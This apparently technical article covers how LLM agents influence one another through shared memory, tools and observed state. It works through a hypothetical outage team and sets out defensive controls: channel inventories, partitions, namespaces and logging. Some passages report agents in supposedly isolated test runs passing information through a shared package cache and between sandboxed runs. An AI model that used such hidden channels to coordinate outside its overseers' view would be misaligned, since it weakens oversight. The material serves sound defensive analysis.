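# Write permissions and divided memory as limits on how strongly AI agents influence one another

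## How agents influence one another through shared memory and tools

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading information, calling a tool or writing a result, and reading what comes back until it finishes the task. A tool is any program the model can run by producing a request in the right format, such as a web search, a database query, or a command that restarts a server. Companies now often put several agents on one job and let them share tools and notes. What one agent writes or does can then change what the others conclude and do. Much of this influence is intended, but some of it turns one agent's mistake into the whole team's mistake. The two are difficult to separate because both occur through the same shared notes and tools.

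### What an agent reads

Apart from what it learned in training, a language model works only from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one call. In a long task, tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages accumulate until they fill the window, as Isabella He explains in *Context engineering* (2026), a guide for developers. Designers therefore add a memory outside the window, such as a database or a folder of files, where the agent can look up what it needs.

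Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such designs, writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In Du's account, the model π chooses an action a at step t from its latest input x, its goals g, and whatever the read operation R fetches from the memory M. The update operation U then produces the memory's next state from its old state, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward r. Actions determine what enters the memory, which in turn shapes later actions. Du adds that a single bad write can therefore do damage for many steps.

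Du's equations describe one agent. If six agents use the same M, an entry that one adds through U is available when another calls R. M is then a shared store, which here means any memory that more than one agent can read, whether or not anyone built it for sharing.

### Six agents and an outage

Suppose that at 14:05 customers of an online shop start getting errors at checkout, and the company assigns six agents to the problem. Five of them investigate the performance metrics, the error logs, the recent software releases, the database and the network, with one agent on each. The sixth, the repair agent, decides what to do about the fault. All six can read and write one shared store of claims and call a tool that restarts servers. The cause, which no agent knows yet, is a release that went out at 13:50. The new code opens database connections without closing them, so eventually none are left.

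*OpsAgent* (2025) describes one such team, a multi-agent system for managing incidents in microservices, which are applications made of many small programs that call one another.

One note in the store can travel as follows:

1. At 14:10 the log agent finds hundreds of lines complaining that no database connection is available. It calls the store's write operation with the text "Database overloaded; this is causing the checkout errors." The first half is a guess and the second half is another.
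2. At 14:18 the repair agent searches the store for the cause of the checkout errors. The search program returns the note, because its wording matches the query.
3. The software that runs the repair agent pastes the note into that agent's prompt, the text it submits to the model, next to the instructions and the record of the agent's own earlier steps. Unless the store has kept the author and the evidence, nothing in the prompt separates the guess from a checked fact.
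4. At 14:20 the repair agent calls the restart tool on the database server.

The log agent never addressed the repair agent and may have had no information that one existed. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, recorded the same path of influence in nearly its simplest form. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a key-value store, which holds values under names. The instructions described the store as a place to save intermediate work and mentioned no other agents. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, agent 0 had to find the digit sum of 861298 and agent 2 the digit sum of 659838, and the answer to both tasks was the product of the two sums. Neither agent had the other's number. Each listed the store's contents, found it empty, worked out its own half (34 and 39), and saved it under the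 name its task used. Each then listed the store again, saw a new name, read the value and submitted the correct answer, 1326. Each model saw only its instructions and the history of its own steps.

The other two agents in that run had self-contained tasks, but both happened to save their results under the same name, so the second value, 77, replaced the first, 52. When Agent 1 tried to read back its 52, it got 77. It noted that the stored value was wrong and submitted 52, so the other agent's output reached Agent 1 but did not change its answer.

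### Coupling

Coupling is how much one agent's output changes because of what another agent wrote or did. It compares what the agent does when the other's entry is present with what it would have done without it. Coupling was strong for the pair that submitted 1326, since neither could have reached the answer alone. Agent 1's final answer showed no coupling, although a log of reads would have shown contact. Following earlier research on learning agents, Abrahamsson and colleagues note that a signal can carry information about its sender without changing its receiver's behaviour. Counting reads is therefore a poor measure of coupling. Measuring it requires running the agent again with the entry removed or altered, enough times to estimate the coupling's strength numerically.

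A channel is a path by which one agent's write can reach another agent. The most visible kind is a message, for which the sender or the controlling program picks the recipient. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) describes an experiment that used messages throughout. A first call to a small language model diagnoses the fault, a second receives that diagnosis and plans the repair, and a third receives the plan and assesses its risks. A wrong diagnosis is certain to enter the planner's prompt, but the routes are easy to diagram.

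Stored entries are harder to trace than direct messages. The writer does not choose the reader, hours may pass between the write and the read, and the search program determines which agents receive which entries. Messages and memory also overlap, since a group chat that keeps its history is a shared store. Many frameworks have agents post to a common pool, from which other agents receive the kinds of message they subscribe to. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, classes such pools as effectively shared state, even though they go by another name.

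Agents can also influence one another without text, by changing what other agents observe. When the repair agent restarts the database server at 14:20, every open connection drops, including those that the faulty release had failed to close. The metrics agent, which has not read the log agent's note, sees the error rate fall to zero and records that restarting the database fixed the problem. The database agent looks for open connections, which would have pointed to the release, and finds almost none. At 14:30 the connections run out again and the errors return. The log agent's note had changed what another agent believed, in the sense of what its answers assert and its actions assume. Deleting that note would not undo the restart's effect on what the metrics and database agents could observe.

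*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes handling agent memory more like bank transactions, describes how one agent writes something to memory, another relies on it as a premise, and a tool call follows. Its running example is a customer-service agent that looks up an order and records that the order qualifies for a refund. If the lookup was wrong and a second agent has already paid the refund, correcting the record doesn't undo the payment.

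### Why a team needs some coupling and not too much

Giving each agent a private memory and private tools is an easy way to cut coupling to zero, but the outage team would then do a lot of work twice and, worse, the agents would miss one another's corrections. Suppose the database agent measures the load at 14:25 and finds it normal. The repair agent can read that result in a shared store and leave the database alone, but without the store it may well restart the server again at 14:35.

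Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in general terms in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*. Shared memory makes it easy for agents to reuse one another's findings, but they overwrite one another and read outdated information. Separate memories isolate the agents and scale better, but their contents diverge unless something synchronises them. They say most real systems combine the two, with local working memory and a few shared items.

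Errors spread for the same reason corrections do, because the store returns whatever matches the query. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists the resulting faults: unauthorized leakage, stale propagation, contradiction persistence and provenance collapse. In the outage, leakage would be a customer's details from the logs appearing in the prompt of an agent not authorized to see them. Stale propagation would be the 14:10 note still circulating after the database agent had measured the load. The contradiction persists if both claims stay in the store with nothing to mark which one holds. Provenance is the record of who wrote a claim, when and from which sources. It collapses when the claim keeps circulating and no agent can trace it to its origin.

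A less obvious problem is that the agents' conclusions are no longer independent. Suppose each of five investigators, working alone, has a 20% chance of wrongly blaming the database. If their errors are independent, all five will blame it wrongly in about one case in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If the other four repeat the first one's note, all five will do so in one case in five. A human reading the final report sees five matching opinions either way. Agents built on the same model probably share some errors even without shared memory, so the rate for a real team lies somewhere between these two, but a shared store raises it. Rewording makes the problem worse, because once the database agent has restated the log agent's guess in its own terms, the store holds two entries that look like separate findings.

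Inspecting the agents one at a time will not catch this, because the repair agent behaved sensibly given the information in its prompt. *Always-On Agents* similarly concludes that safety checks on each agent are not enough for security when shared memory can carry compromised content from one agent to another.

### Older forms of the problem

Programmers encountered influence through shared memory fifty years ago, between the separate pieces of a program, called modules. *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) defines coupling as the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules. When several modules use the same area of data, which the paper calls a common environment, they depend on one another in a way programmers came to call common coupling. Every module that uses the area is tied to every other, even if their functions are unrelated. According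 to the paper, M modules sharing N data items have N × M × (M − 1) paths along which an error or a change can spread, so three modules sharing 25 variables have 150. By the same formula, six agents sharing 40 notes would have 1,200.

Their remedy was to split the shared data into groups and give each module access only to the groups it needs. Two groups of three agents, each sharing 20 notes, would have 240 paths. The formula counts every possible path equally, and it is a rougher guide for agents than for programs. A programmer can search the code for every reference to a variable, but Yu and colleagues observe that dependencies between agents are implicit. Two notes can also conflict in meaning without sharing a name.

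Artificial intelligence already had its own version by then, Hearsay-II, developed between 1971 and 1976. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, identifies it as the first blackboard system. It recognised connected speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly. According to Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, its specialist programs, such as one for syllables and another for phrases, communicated through a global database called the blackboard. Any of them could post an entry or modify an existing one, and a new entry could set off other programs. The blackboard was much like the outage team's store, but it differed greatly in that every entry was a hypothesis with a credibility rating. Rival hypotheses stayed side by side until the evidence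 distinguished between them. Li and colleagues complain that in current agent memories, each accepted write counts as a truth to act on at once.

Linda, a programming language that Gelernter published in 1985, turned the shared area into a general means of communication. Programs exchange data through a "tuple space", a common pool of small labelled records. The operation `out` adds a record, `in` removes one, and `read` copies one without removing it. *Generative Communication in Linda* stresses that a record belongs to no program once it is in the pool. The sender needs no information about the receiver and can finish running before the receiver starts. This is convenient for the programmer, and it also lets the log agent's note steer an agent that joins the investigation an hour later.

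The closest parallel to the restart comes from biology. In 1959 the entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for coordination through traces that actions leave in a shared medium. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes the termite behavior behind the term. Termites repairing a nest at first drop mud more or less at random, but each deposit stimulates other termites to add to it, and small heaps grow into columns. Ants' scent trails work the same way, with each ant that finds food reinforcing the path for the next. No insect needs a plan or a direct signal from another. Later work builds on whatever came first, and the position of the first heap may be an accident. Similarly, an early note about the database can lead one agent after another to examine the database and add more text about it, while none of them reads the release log.

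Three controls limit influence through these channels. Partitions divide memory and tools into spaces with different sets of readers and writers, so an entry or a restart affects fewer agents. A write policy sets which agents may add, change or delete which entries. A hypothesis tier keeps unproven claims separate from a validated tier, which admits only claims that have passed a stated check.

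## Finding every place where one agent's writing reaches another

Partitions, write policies and a hypothesis tier can only limit channels that the designers know about, and agents can communicate through things that weren't built for communication. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during tests used a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software, as a message board. The first step is therefore to list everything that one agent can change and another can observe.

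Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a table for finding hidden paths between programs on one computer. It was meant to catch a program leaking secrets to an accomplice through something people don't normally think of as holding data, such as the flag showing that a file is locked. In a team of agents, the same paths can carry an honest mistake. The agents' inventory should also include ordinary files and messages, which Kemmerer left to the computer's access rules.

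Adapted to agents, the procedure has five steps:

1. List every resource that any agent can change. Under each, list the attributes that can change separately, such as a file's name, contents and size.
2. For each attribute, write down which agents can change it and which can observe it.
3. Draw an arrow from each agent that can change the attribute to each other agent that can observe it, and label the arrow with the attribute.
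4. Follow the arrows through intermediate agents, and add the indirect paths until no new ones appear.
5. Test the result by planting a marker and checking which agents can read it.

### Where to look

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) provide a starting list of seven places where data can travel: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and artifacts such as generated files. They gave teams of agents tasks involving private records and checked three of the seven places for details that the task did not require. Such details appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. In 68.9% of the team runs, they appeared in at least one of the three places, so a reviewer who read only the final outputs would have missed the leak in 41.7% of runs. The models date from 2024 and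 newer ones may leak at different rates, but the list of places still applies.

Names and status flags are easy to overlook because they hold so little text. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler together with no program assigning the work. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file in a shared folder, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`, and the others saw from the file's name that the task was taken and picked something else. The agents also kept progress files and notes on failed approaches where later sessions could read them. Anthropic has since documented agent teams that coordinate through a shared task list and direct messages. Even an empty file can carry information. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives a file's existence its own row in a small example table, because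 creating or destroying the file changes it.

Putting agents in separate folders may also not fully isolate them. Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code, can give each agent its own working directory. According to Git's manual, the new directory shares everything with the original repository except files specific to that directory, such as `HEAD` and `index`. Two agents in different directories can therefore affect each other through the repository's shared records.

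### The outage team's inventory

Suppose the six agents investigating the checkout errors have a shared task list in addition to the claim store and the restart tool. The metrics, log and database agents run on one machine and share a folder for temporary files. The metrics, log and network agents send their monitoring queries through a shared cache, which saves each answer for a few minutes. The software that runs the team also records every tool call for the engineer on duty.

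| Attribute | Agents that can change it | Agents that can observe it | Direct arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and text of claims in the store | All six | All six | 30 |
| Open and claimed tasks on the task list | All six | All six | 30 |
| Names and contents of scratch files | Metrics, log, database | Metrics, log, database | 6 |
| Saved answers in the query cache | Metrics, log, network | Metrics, log, network | 6 |
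| Checkout error rate | All six, by restarting a server | Metrics | 5 |
| Open database connections | All six, by restarting a server | Database | 5 |
| Lines in the error log | All six, by restarting a server | Log | 5 |
| Record of tool calls | All six, by calling tools | None (engineer only) | 0 |
| Record of software releases | None | Release | 0 |

The count leaves out arrows from an agent to itself because, as Kemmerer points out, there is no channel if a program can sense only its own changes. Removing the claim store would take away 30 of the 87 arrows, but every agent could still reach every other through the task list. An agent that claims a task called "fix overloaded database" gives the rest of the team much the same information as the log agent's note does.

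The two rows with no arrows are useful too. The tool-call record becomes a channel if someone gives an agent access to it, or if the engineer reads it and passes something on. No agent can alter the release record, so it's the only evidence in the table that the team cannot have contaminated. It also contains the cause, the release at 13:50.

One agent can influence another even when no direct arrow connects them. Suppose the company wants the metrics agent's opinion to be independent, so it cuts that agent off from the claim store, the task list, the scratch folder and the cache. The metrics agent still reads the error rate, which the repair agent can change by restarting a server. The repair agent reads the claim store before deciding whether to restart. The log agent's guess in the store can therefore lead to a restart that changes the metrics agent's measurements, as it did at 14:20.

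Kemmerer finds such paths with a mechanical rule. In the original table, each column is an operation, and each cell shows whether it reads or modifies an attribute. If operation A reads something that operation B modifies, A also gets a read mark for everything B reads. Kemmerer repeats this until no new marks appear, which gives the transitive closure. For a team, each column can be an agent, because anything an agent has read may affect anything it writes afterwards. The metrics agent then gets a read mark for the claim store, even though it has no permission to open that store.

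Blocking that path completely would mean forbidding restarts, which is a serious drawback during an outage. It is probably better to add a channel that shows the metrics agent the time of each restart, so that it can allow for the effect when it interprets the error rate.

A table like this is weaker at catching influence through timing. If the database agent runs a heavy query, the network agent's test may take longer and the network agent may report a slow network, even though neither agent has written anything the other reads. The slides from UT Austin limit the read-and-modify table to stored information. Kemmerer checks timing separately, by asking whether one program can change how long another waits and whether the other has a clock. For the outage team, this means also checking the processors, network links and usage limits that agents share.

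### Testing whether the separation is real

Kemmerer says the method raises confidence but doesn't guarantee that it finds every channel. Diagrams and settings can also differ from what the software does, so a test is worth running as well.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing AI agents, each of which has many parallel runs that are supposed to be separate. In some of them, they also tried to pass information between runs. In one set-up, they placed a freshly generated random marker in one run's environment and tried to read it from another's. All three markers they tried arrived intact. A read attempted before the marker was sent had failed, and the receiving side had no copy of the file, so the information must have crossed during the test. When they switched off the receiver's network, the read failed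 again.

Other set-ups kept runs apart. One gave each run its own network, where the sender could read its marker but the receiver's request timed out. Another built fresh data for every run. Wu and colleagues also found a leak at the scoring stage of one set-up. Two attempts had result files with different names but shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite the other's work.

The outage team can copy this test. An engineer has the log agent write a random string into its scratch folder, then has each of the other five agents try to list the folder or read the string. The engineer repeats this for every row of the table and retries the reads after the log agent has finished, because files and cached answers can outlast the agent that made them. A failed read is good evidence about one route under one configuration, but little evidence about routes that nobody thought to try.

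### Whether agents use a channel nobody mentioned

An open path might not matter if agents ignored it. The Tampere University experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested whether they do. The run described earlier, in which two agents combined the digit sums 34 and 39, came from a much larger set of runs covering nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

As in that run, two of the four agents always held halves of one problem, and the other two worked on problems of their own. All four were copies of one model, and each had up to 20 steps to list the names in the store, read or write an entry, or submit an answer. A listing showed entry names but not their authors, so an agent could tell its own entries from the others' only by remembering what it had written.

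The researchers counted runs with a cross-agent read, in which an agent read an entry whose current value another agent had written. They also counted joint successes, in which both agents in the pair submitted the correct answer. In the original version of the experiment, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra each made cross-agent reads in all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100.

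A no-store control removed the store from the instructions, along with the three operations for using it. GPT-5 nano's joint successes fell from 15 of 49 runs to 0 of 49. But this control took away the agents' place to keep their own notes as well as their contact with each other. The researchers therefore added a private-store condition, which kept the instructions and operations the same but gave each agent a store that only it could see. They also tried deleting the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, out of 50 runs per cell, for the original software and a version that a second researcher built.

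| Store | Recheck request | Cross-agent reads, original / rebuilt | Joint successes, original / rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Present | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared | Removed | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private | Present | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Private | Removed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With private stores, the agents could not read one another's entries, so the zeros for reads were guaranteed. The finding is that joint success was also zero. Both agents still wrote down their halves in all 50 runs, and they used the store more often than before, but neither ever got the half it was missing.

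The recheck request works by changing when agents list the store. Every member of a pair listed the store at its first step, when it was empty, and the partner typically wrote one step later. With the request, 99 of 100 agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one listed the store again after the partner had written, while none did without it. Agents without the request also wrote less often, but at least one member of the pair still saved its half in 28 of 50 runs of the original version and 23 of 50 of the rebuilt one, and no listing ever showed that entry to its partner. Kemmerer's conditions for a channel include some mechanism that puts the sender's and receiver's steps in the right order, and here ordinary advice to check one's work was enough to do that.

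Once a listing had shown an agent an entry by another agent, a cross-agent read almost always followed (in 493 of 501 such runs across both versions). Models that rarely made cross-agent reads mostly had nothing to find, because their copies did not share their results. Gemini 3.7 Flash never wrote an entry in 100 runs of the original version, but when the researchers put the partner's half in the store beforehand, it solved the problem in 50 of 50 runs in both versions.

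The inventory should therefore list everything agents are able to read, even if they haven't read it so far. A log of the earlier Gemini runs would have shown an unused channel, but one useful entry would have led agents to use it. The inventory should also be checked again whenever someone edits the instructions, since a single sentence took GPT-6 Astra from 1 run in 50 to all 50 with no change in permissions.

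### How well the result held up

The second researcher, from the same group, rebuilt the environment from a written protocol without seeing the original code or results. Before the two researchers exchanged outcomes, they exchanged hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal any later change to a file. However, the original author had seen some early figures from the rebuilt version before running most of the main study. The comparisons in the table are more reliable because both researchers fixed the design of that part before either collected data for it.

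The general pattern recurred, but some rates changed a lot. GPT-5.4 mini made cross-agent reads in 26 of 49 valid runs in the original main study and 7 of 28 in the rebuilt one. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of its 50 runs in the rebuilt version because it put several commands in one reply, which the software rejected. When the second researcher wrote new instructions, GPT-6 Astra achieved joint success in only 13 of 50 runs. A company therefore can't apply a rate from this experiment to its own agents. But joint success never occurred without a cross-agent read in the main study's 1,214 valid runs.

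The tasks also made the partner's entry easy to find, because their text named both halves of the calculation. Of the 615 cross-agent reads in the original main study, 396 used one of those names. The outage team has no agreed names, but its store returns entries whose wording matches a query, so the repair agent can find the log agent's note without knowing the note's name. Teams that mix different models have not been tested and may behave differently.

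### Accidents and intent

Some cross-agent reads are only name collisions, as when the agent described earlier looked up `eighth_term` to retrieve its own 52 and got another agent's 77. This happened much more often with GPT-5 nano under the second researcher's instructions, where it often used names such as `calc` and `temp`. It made 76 cross-agent reads in 17 runs, and in 61 of those reads the agent was looking up a name it had written itself. No pair solved its problem. If we count only reads of names that the reader had never written, 2 of the 17 runs remain.

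Even when an agent reads something useful that another agent wrote, this does not show that the writer meant to communicate. GPT-6 Astra's pairs saved their halves in 50 of 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. Without the recheck request, the figures were 28 and 23 with a shared store and 27 and 20 with a private one. The agents could not tell which kind of store they had, so these results are consistent with agents keeping notes for themselves and provide no evidence that they were leaving messages.

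The readers' recorded reasoning supports the same conclusion. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched it for any mention of another worker, agent or person, and found one for 21 of the 381 pair members that had made a cross-agent read. In 20 of those cases, the mention came before the agent had seen anyone else's entry, so the idea probably came from the wording of the task. Most readers were looking up a value that their task had named. It is still unknown whether agents ever write in order to be read, and finding out would take an experiment that varies what the writer knows about its readers.

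For the outage team, the distinction matters less than it might seem, because the log agent's guess could cause a restart without the agent intending anything. A safeguard that looks only for agents trying to contact one another would have missed this influence.

### Separate, namespace and log

Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any state that agents share as a communication channel by default. Designers should keep state separate unless they intend agents to share it, divide shared state into namespaces, and log which agent made each write.

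In the outage team, the scratch folder and the query cache are shared only for convenience. Giving each agent its own folder and cache removes 12 arrows, though some queries will be repeated. The claim store has to stay shared, so its entries need namespaces, which start each entry's name with the name of its writer. If the log and database agents both save a claim called `database_load`, the store then holds `log/database_load` and `database/database_load`, and neither replaces the other. Namespaces prevent this kind of accident as long as the software, not the agents, adds the prefix. They don't stop agents from reading wrong claims or from clashing over an entry that both are supposed to edit. Preventing those clashes requires version checks.

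The log should record who made each write and when, and for each read, who read the value and who wrote it. A simple query can then find the reads where one agent received a value another had written, leaving out names the reader had written itself. For the outage, the query would return a line at 14:18, when the repair agent read the log agent's note. It would return nothing for the metrics agent, which learned of the restart only through the error rate. The log therefore also needs an entry for every tool call that changes something another agent measures.

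## Measuring how strongly agents influence one another

The log shows that the repair agent received the log agent's note at 14:18 and called the restart tool at 14:20, but not whether it would have restarted the server anyway. To find out, someone has to change what the agent reads and see how much its output changes. Researchers have recently quantified such changes, but their figures measure different things and are easy to misread.

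### The coupling gain

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measures how closely one agent's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows another's. Yang shows an agent several different values for a neighbour's opinion and records the agent's updated opinion each time. The slope of a regression line through the results is the coupling gain, γ. A slope of 0 means that the agent ignores its neighbour, and a slope of 1 means that the agent's opinion moves one point for every point the neighbour's moves.

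In the outage, the agents could each estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the database caused the checkout errors. If the repair agent answers 41 when the log agent says 30, 47 when the log agent says 50, and 53 when the log agent says 70, each 20-point change in the log agent's estimate moves the repair agent's by 6 points, so the gain is 6/20, or 0.3.

Yang measured a gain of 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. With 20 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals were less than 0.025 wide, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

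In a separate comparison, Yang replaced the neighbour's opinion with an impersonal number, which influenced agents about as strongly. With DeepSeek, the gain was 0.50 for the number and 0.47 for a neighbour. With Claude, it was 0.09 for the number and 0.11 for a neighbour. Yang concludes that the gain measures how much an agent responds to evidence in its prompt, rather than anything specifically social. If that also holds for shared stores, removing the log agent's name from its note would do little to weaken the note's influence.

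### From one reply to a lasting difference

A gain describes a single update, but agents in a team read one another repeatedly. To predict where their opinions end up, Yang uses a model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 for groups of people:

x(t+1) = γWx(t) + (1−γ)x(0)

Here x(t) is the list of all the agents' opinions after t rounds, and x(0) is the list of their starting opinions. W is a table of weights. Each row shows how one agent divides its attention among the others, so each row adds up to 1. In every round, an agent's new opinion is a mixture of its neighbours' current opinions, with weight γ, and its own starting opinion, with weight 1−γ.

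Suppose the database agent starts at 20 and the log agent at 80, and each reads only the other. The update becomes:

database agent: x₁(t+1) = γx₂(t) + (1−γ)20

log agent: x₂(t+1) = γx₁(t) + (1−γ)80

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap between them, D(t+1) = −γD(t) + (1−γ)60. The gap stops changing when D(t+1) equals D(t), which happens at

D = 60(1−γ)/(1+γ)

The final gap is about 44 when γ is 0.15 and about 24 when γ is 0.43. If a partition cuts the link, neither agent gets new information from the other and the gap stays at 60. If the log agent can read the database agent's measurements but the database agent can't read the log agent's, the database agent stays at 20 and the gap settles at 60(1−γ).

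| Coupling gain | Both read each other | Only the log agent reads | Neither reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.43 | 24 | 34 | 60 |

These figures depend on each agent holding on to its starting opinion. When Yang checked, the models that moved most in group discussion, Claude and GPT-5.5, gave their starting opinion almost no weight (0.08 at most) and held on to their most recent one. If the two outage agents did the same, the gap between them would be multiplied by 1−2γ every round, where γ is the gain. At a gain of 0.15, the gap would fall from 60 to 42 after one round and to about 10 after five. At 0.43, it would fall to about 1 after two. A smaller gain would therefore delay agreement without preventing it, and only cutting the link would still preserve the gap.

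Designers can use prompts to change how strongly agents influence one another. Yang found that telling agents to stick to their own views kept their opinions from converging. The outage team could have each agent make a first assessment before it reads the store, then keep that assessment in the agent's prompt throughout the investigation.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out another limit of the model, which is that averaging can never produce an opinion outside the range the agents started with. Two agents at 20 and 80, for example, cannot both end at 5. But they should both end there if they combine their notes, see that the connections ran out while the load was normal, and realise that a software release is to blame. The equation is useful for estimating how a guess spreads, but it leaves out discoveries like this one, which make sharing worthwhile.

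### Why the measurement has to match the team

Yang also tested whether the one-to-one gain predicts how closely a whole group would converge, and found that it ranked the groups in reverse order. In each group, six copies of a model discussed a question in ordinary text for several rounds. DeepSeek had the highest gain, but its groups' opinions stayed far apart. Claude and GPT-5.5 had the lowest gains, and their groups ended within about 3 to 5 points of agreement.

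The gain depended on both the form of the message and the number of neighbours. When a single neighbour gave an argument in words instead of a number, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Claude's gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42 when it faced five neighbours who gave numbers. DeepSeek barely moved when it faced a group that argued in text, with a gain of 0.01 or less. This last result is hard to explain with any model based on weighted averages, because five neighbours who agree should influence an agent at least as much as one.

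Yang therefore measured how strongly a free-text group pulled a single agent and used that to predict the outcomes of the group discussions. Across 16 models, those with a stronger group pull tended to end with a smaller spread of opinions (r = −0.70, p = 0.008). The prediction is imperfect, since Mixtral 8x22B, for example, had a high group pull but its groups did not converge. There is weaker evidence that one-to-one and group pull run in opposite directions (15 models, p = 0.07).

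*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to group discussions and estimated average susceptibility to peers at over 80%, about twice the highest of Yang's one-to-one gains. The two studies fitted their numbers differently, so the results are only roughly comparable, but a company can't look up a model's gain and apply it to a team of six.

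In Yang's free-text discussions, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups also disagreed more when each agent could read fewer others. They ended with a spread of about 35 points when each agent could read two others, about 8 when it could read four, and 5 or less when it could read everyone. So even a partial limit on what agents can read may preserve some disagreement, at least for a while.

### Agreement without influence

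Agents can agree without having influenced one another, because copies of one model share the same training. Yang tests whether agreement comes from influence or shared training by changing the group's starting opinions. The final opinion should follow the starting average if agents are averaging one another's opinions, but should stay the same if they are reverting to an answer learned in training. On the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water, groups of Qwen agents moved to 71%, the correct value, whether they started low or high. Groups of DeepSeek agents stayed at their starting average.

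The outage team could easily show the same pattern. If the underlying model associates "no database connection available" with an overloaded database, all six agents may blame the database even without a shared store, so partitioning the store would not help.

Statistics computed from logs alone can't establish whether one agent influenced another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, telling each group only whether its total was too high or too low. Riedl measured how much two agents' current guesses together revealed about their next guesses beyond what either revealed alone. Such measures can detect that agents' behaviour fits together over time, but Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events. In the outage, the metrics and database agents' reports would change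 together after the restart even if neither agent had read anything the other wrote.

### The Coupling Amplification Factor

*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) compares agents with and without communication. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each played a different character, such as an activist or a traditionalist. Over ten rounds, they judged gender stereotypes in job scenarios by dividing 100% probability among five categories. When they could communicate, each agent periodically received a message with its own previous answer, the average of the others' answers, and instructions for weighting the two, such as 60% and 40%.

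The measure is a ratio:

CAF = average JSD with communication / average JSD in the baseline

CAF stands for Coupling Amplification Factor, and the baseline is a set of agents working in isolation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions p and q are. With m as their midpoint, (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

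where the sums run over the categories. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

Liu found a CAF of 0.803 with communication (95% interval 0.740 to 0.873). In a second group with the same set-up but no messages, the CAF was 0.978, which is not distinguishable from 1. When Liu replaced the other agents' average with irrelevant encyclopedia text, the CAF was 1.082, so extra text alone does not explain the lower CAF with communication.

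Liu reads a CAF below 1 as agents becoming more alike, but the ratio doesn't measure that directly. The JSD compares an agent's new answer with its own previous answer, after any blending with the others' average. It does not compare one agent with another. Suppose two agents work in isolation, with no blending, and one always answers 80 while the other always answers 20. Their JSD is 0 even though they remain 60 points apart. If two agents moved together from 80 to 20, the JSD would show a large shift even though they agreed throughout. The CAF therefore can't establish that agents became more alike, but Liu also compared agents directly in a smaller set of runs, and there the communicating agents were more alike.

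The experiment also lacks a self-only control, in which agents would receive only their own previous answer and the weighting instruction. Seeing its own previous answer in the message could by itself have made an agent's answers steadier, so Liu treats the drop to 0.803 as an upper limit on the effect of other agents. The direction of the effect may also depend on group size, since the ratio rose to 1.143 with three agents, although Liu gives no confidence interval for that figure.

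*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control. Three copies of a model answered questions over several rounds. In one condition, they read one another's responses. In the other, called reflection, each saw only its own previous response. Compared with reflection, reading the others' responses raised the rate at which all three agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Both conditions had the same number of rounds, so extra time to think can't account for the increase.

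In one version of the experiment, Liu switched the other agents' answers on and off within a run. Agents' shifts shrank when the answers were in the prompt (an average JSD of 0.046, against 0.116 without them) and returned to normal as soon as the answers were removed. This suggests that hiding an entry in a shared store ends its direct effect on later prompts, but it would not remove what agents had already written because of it.

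### Exposure, access and adoption

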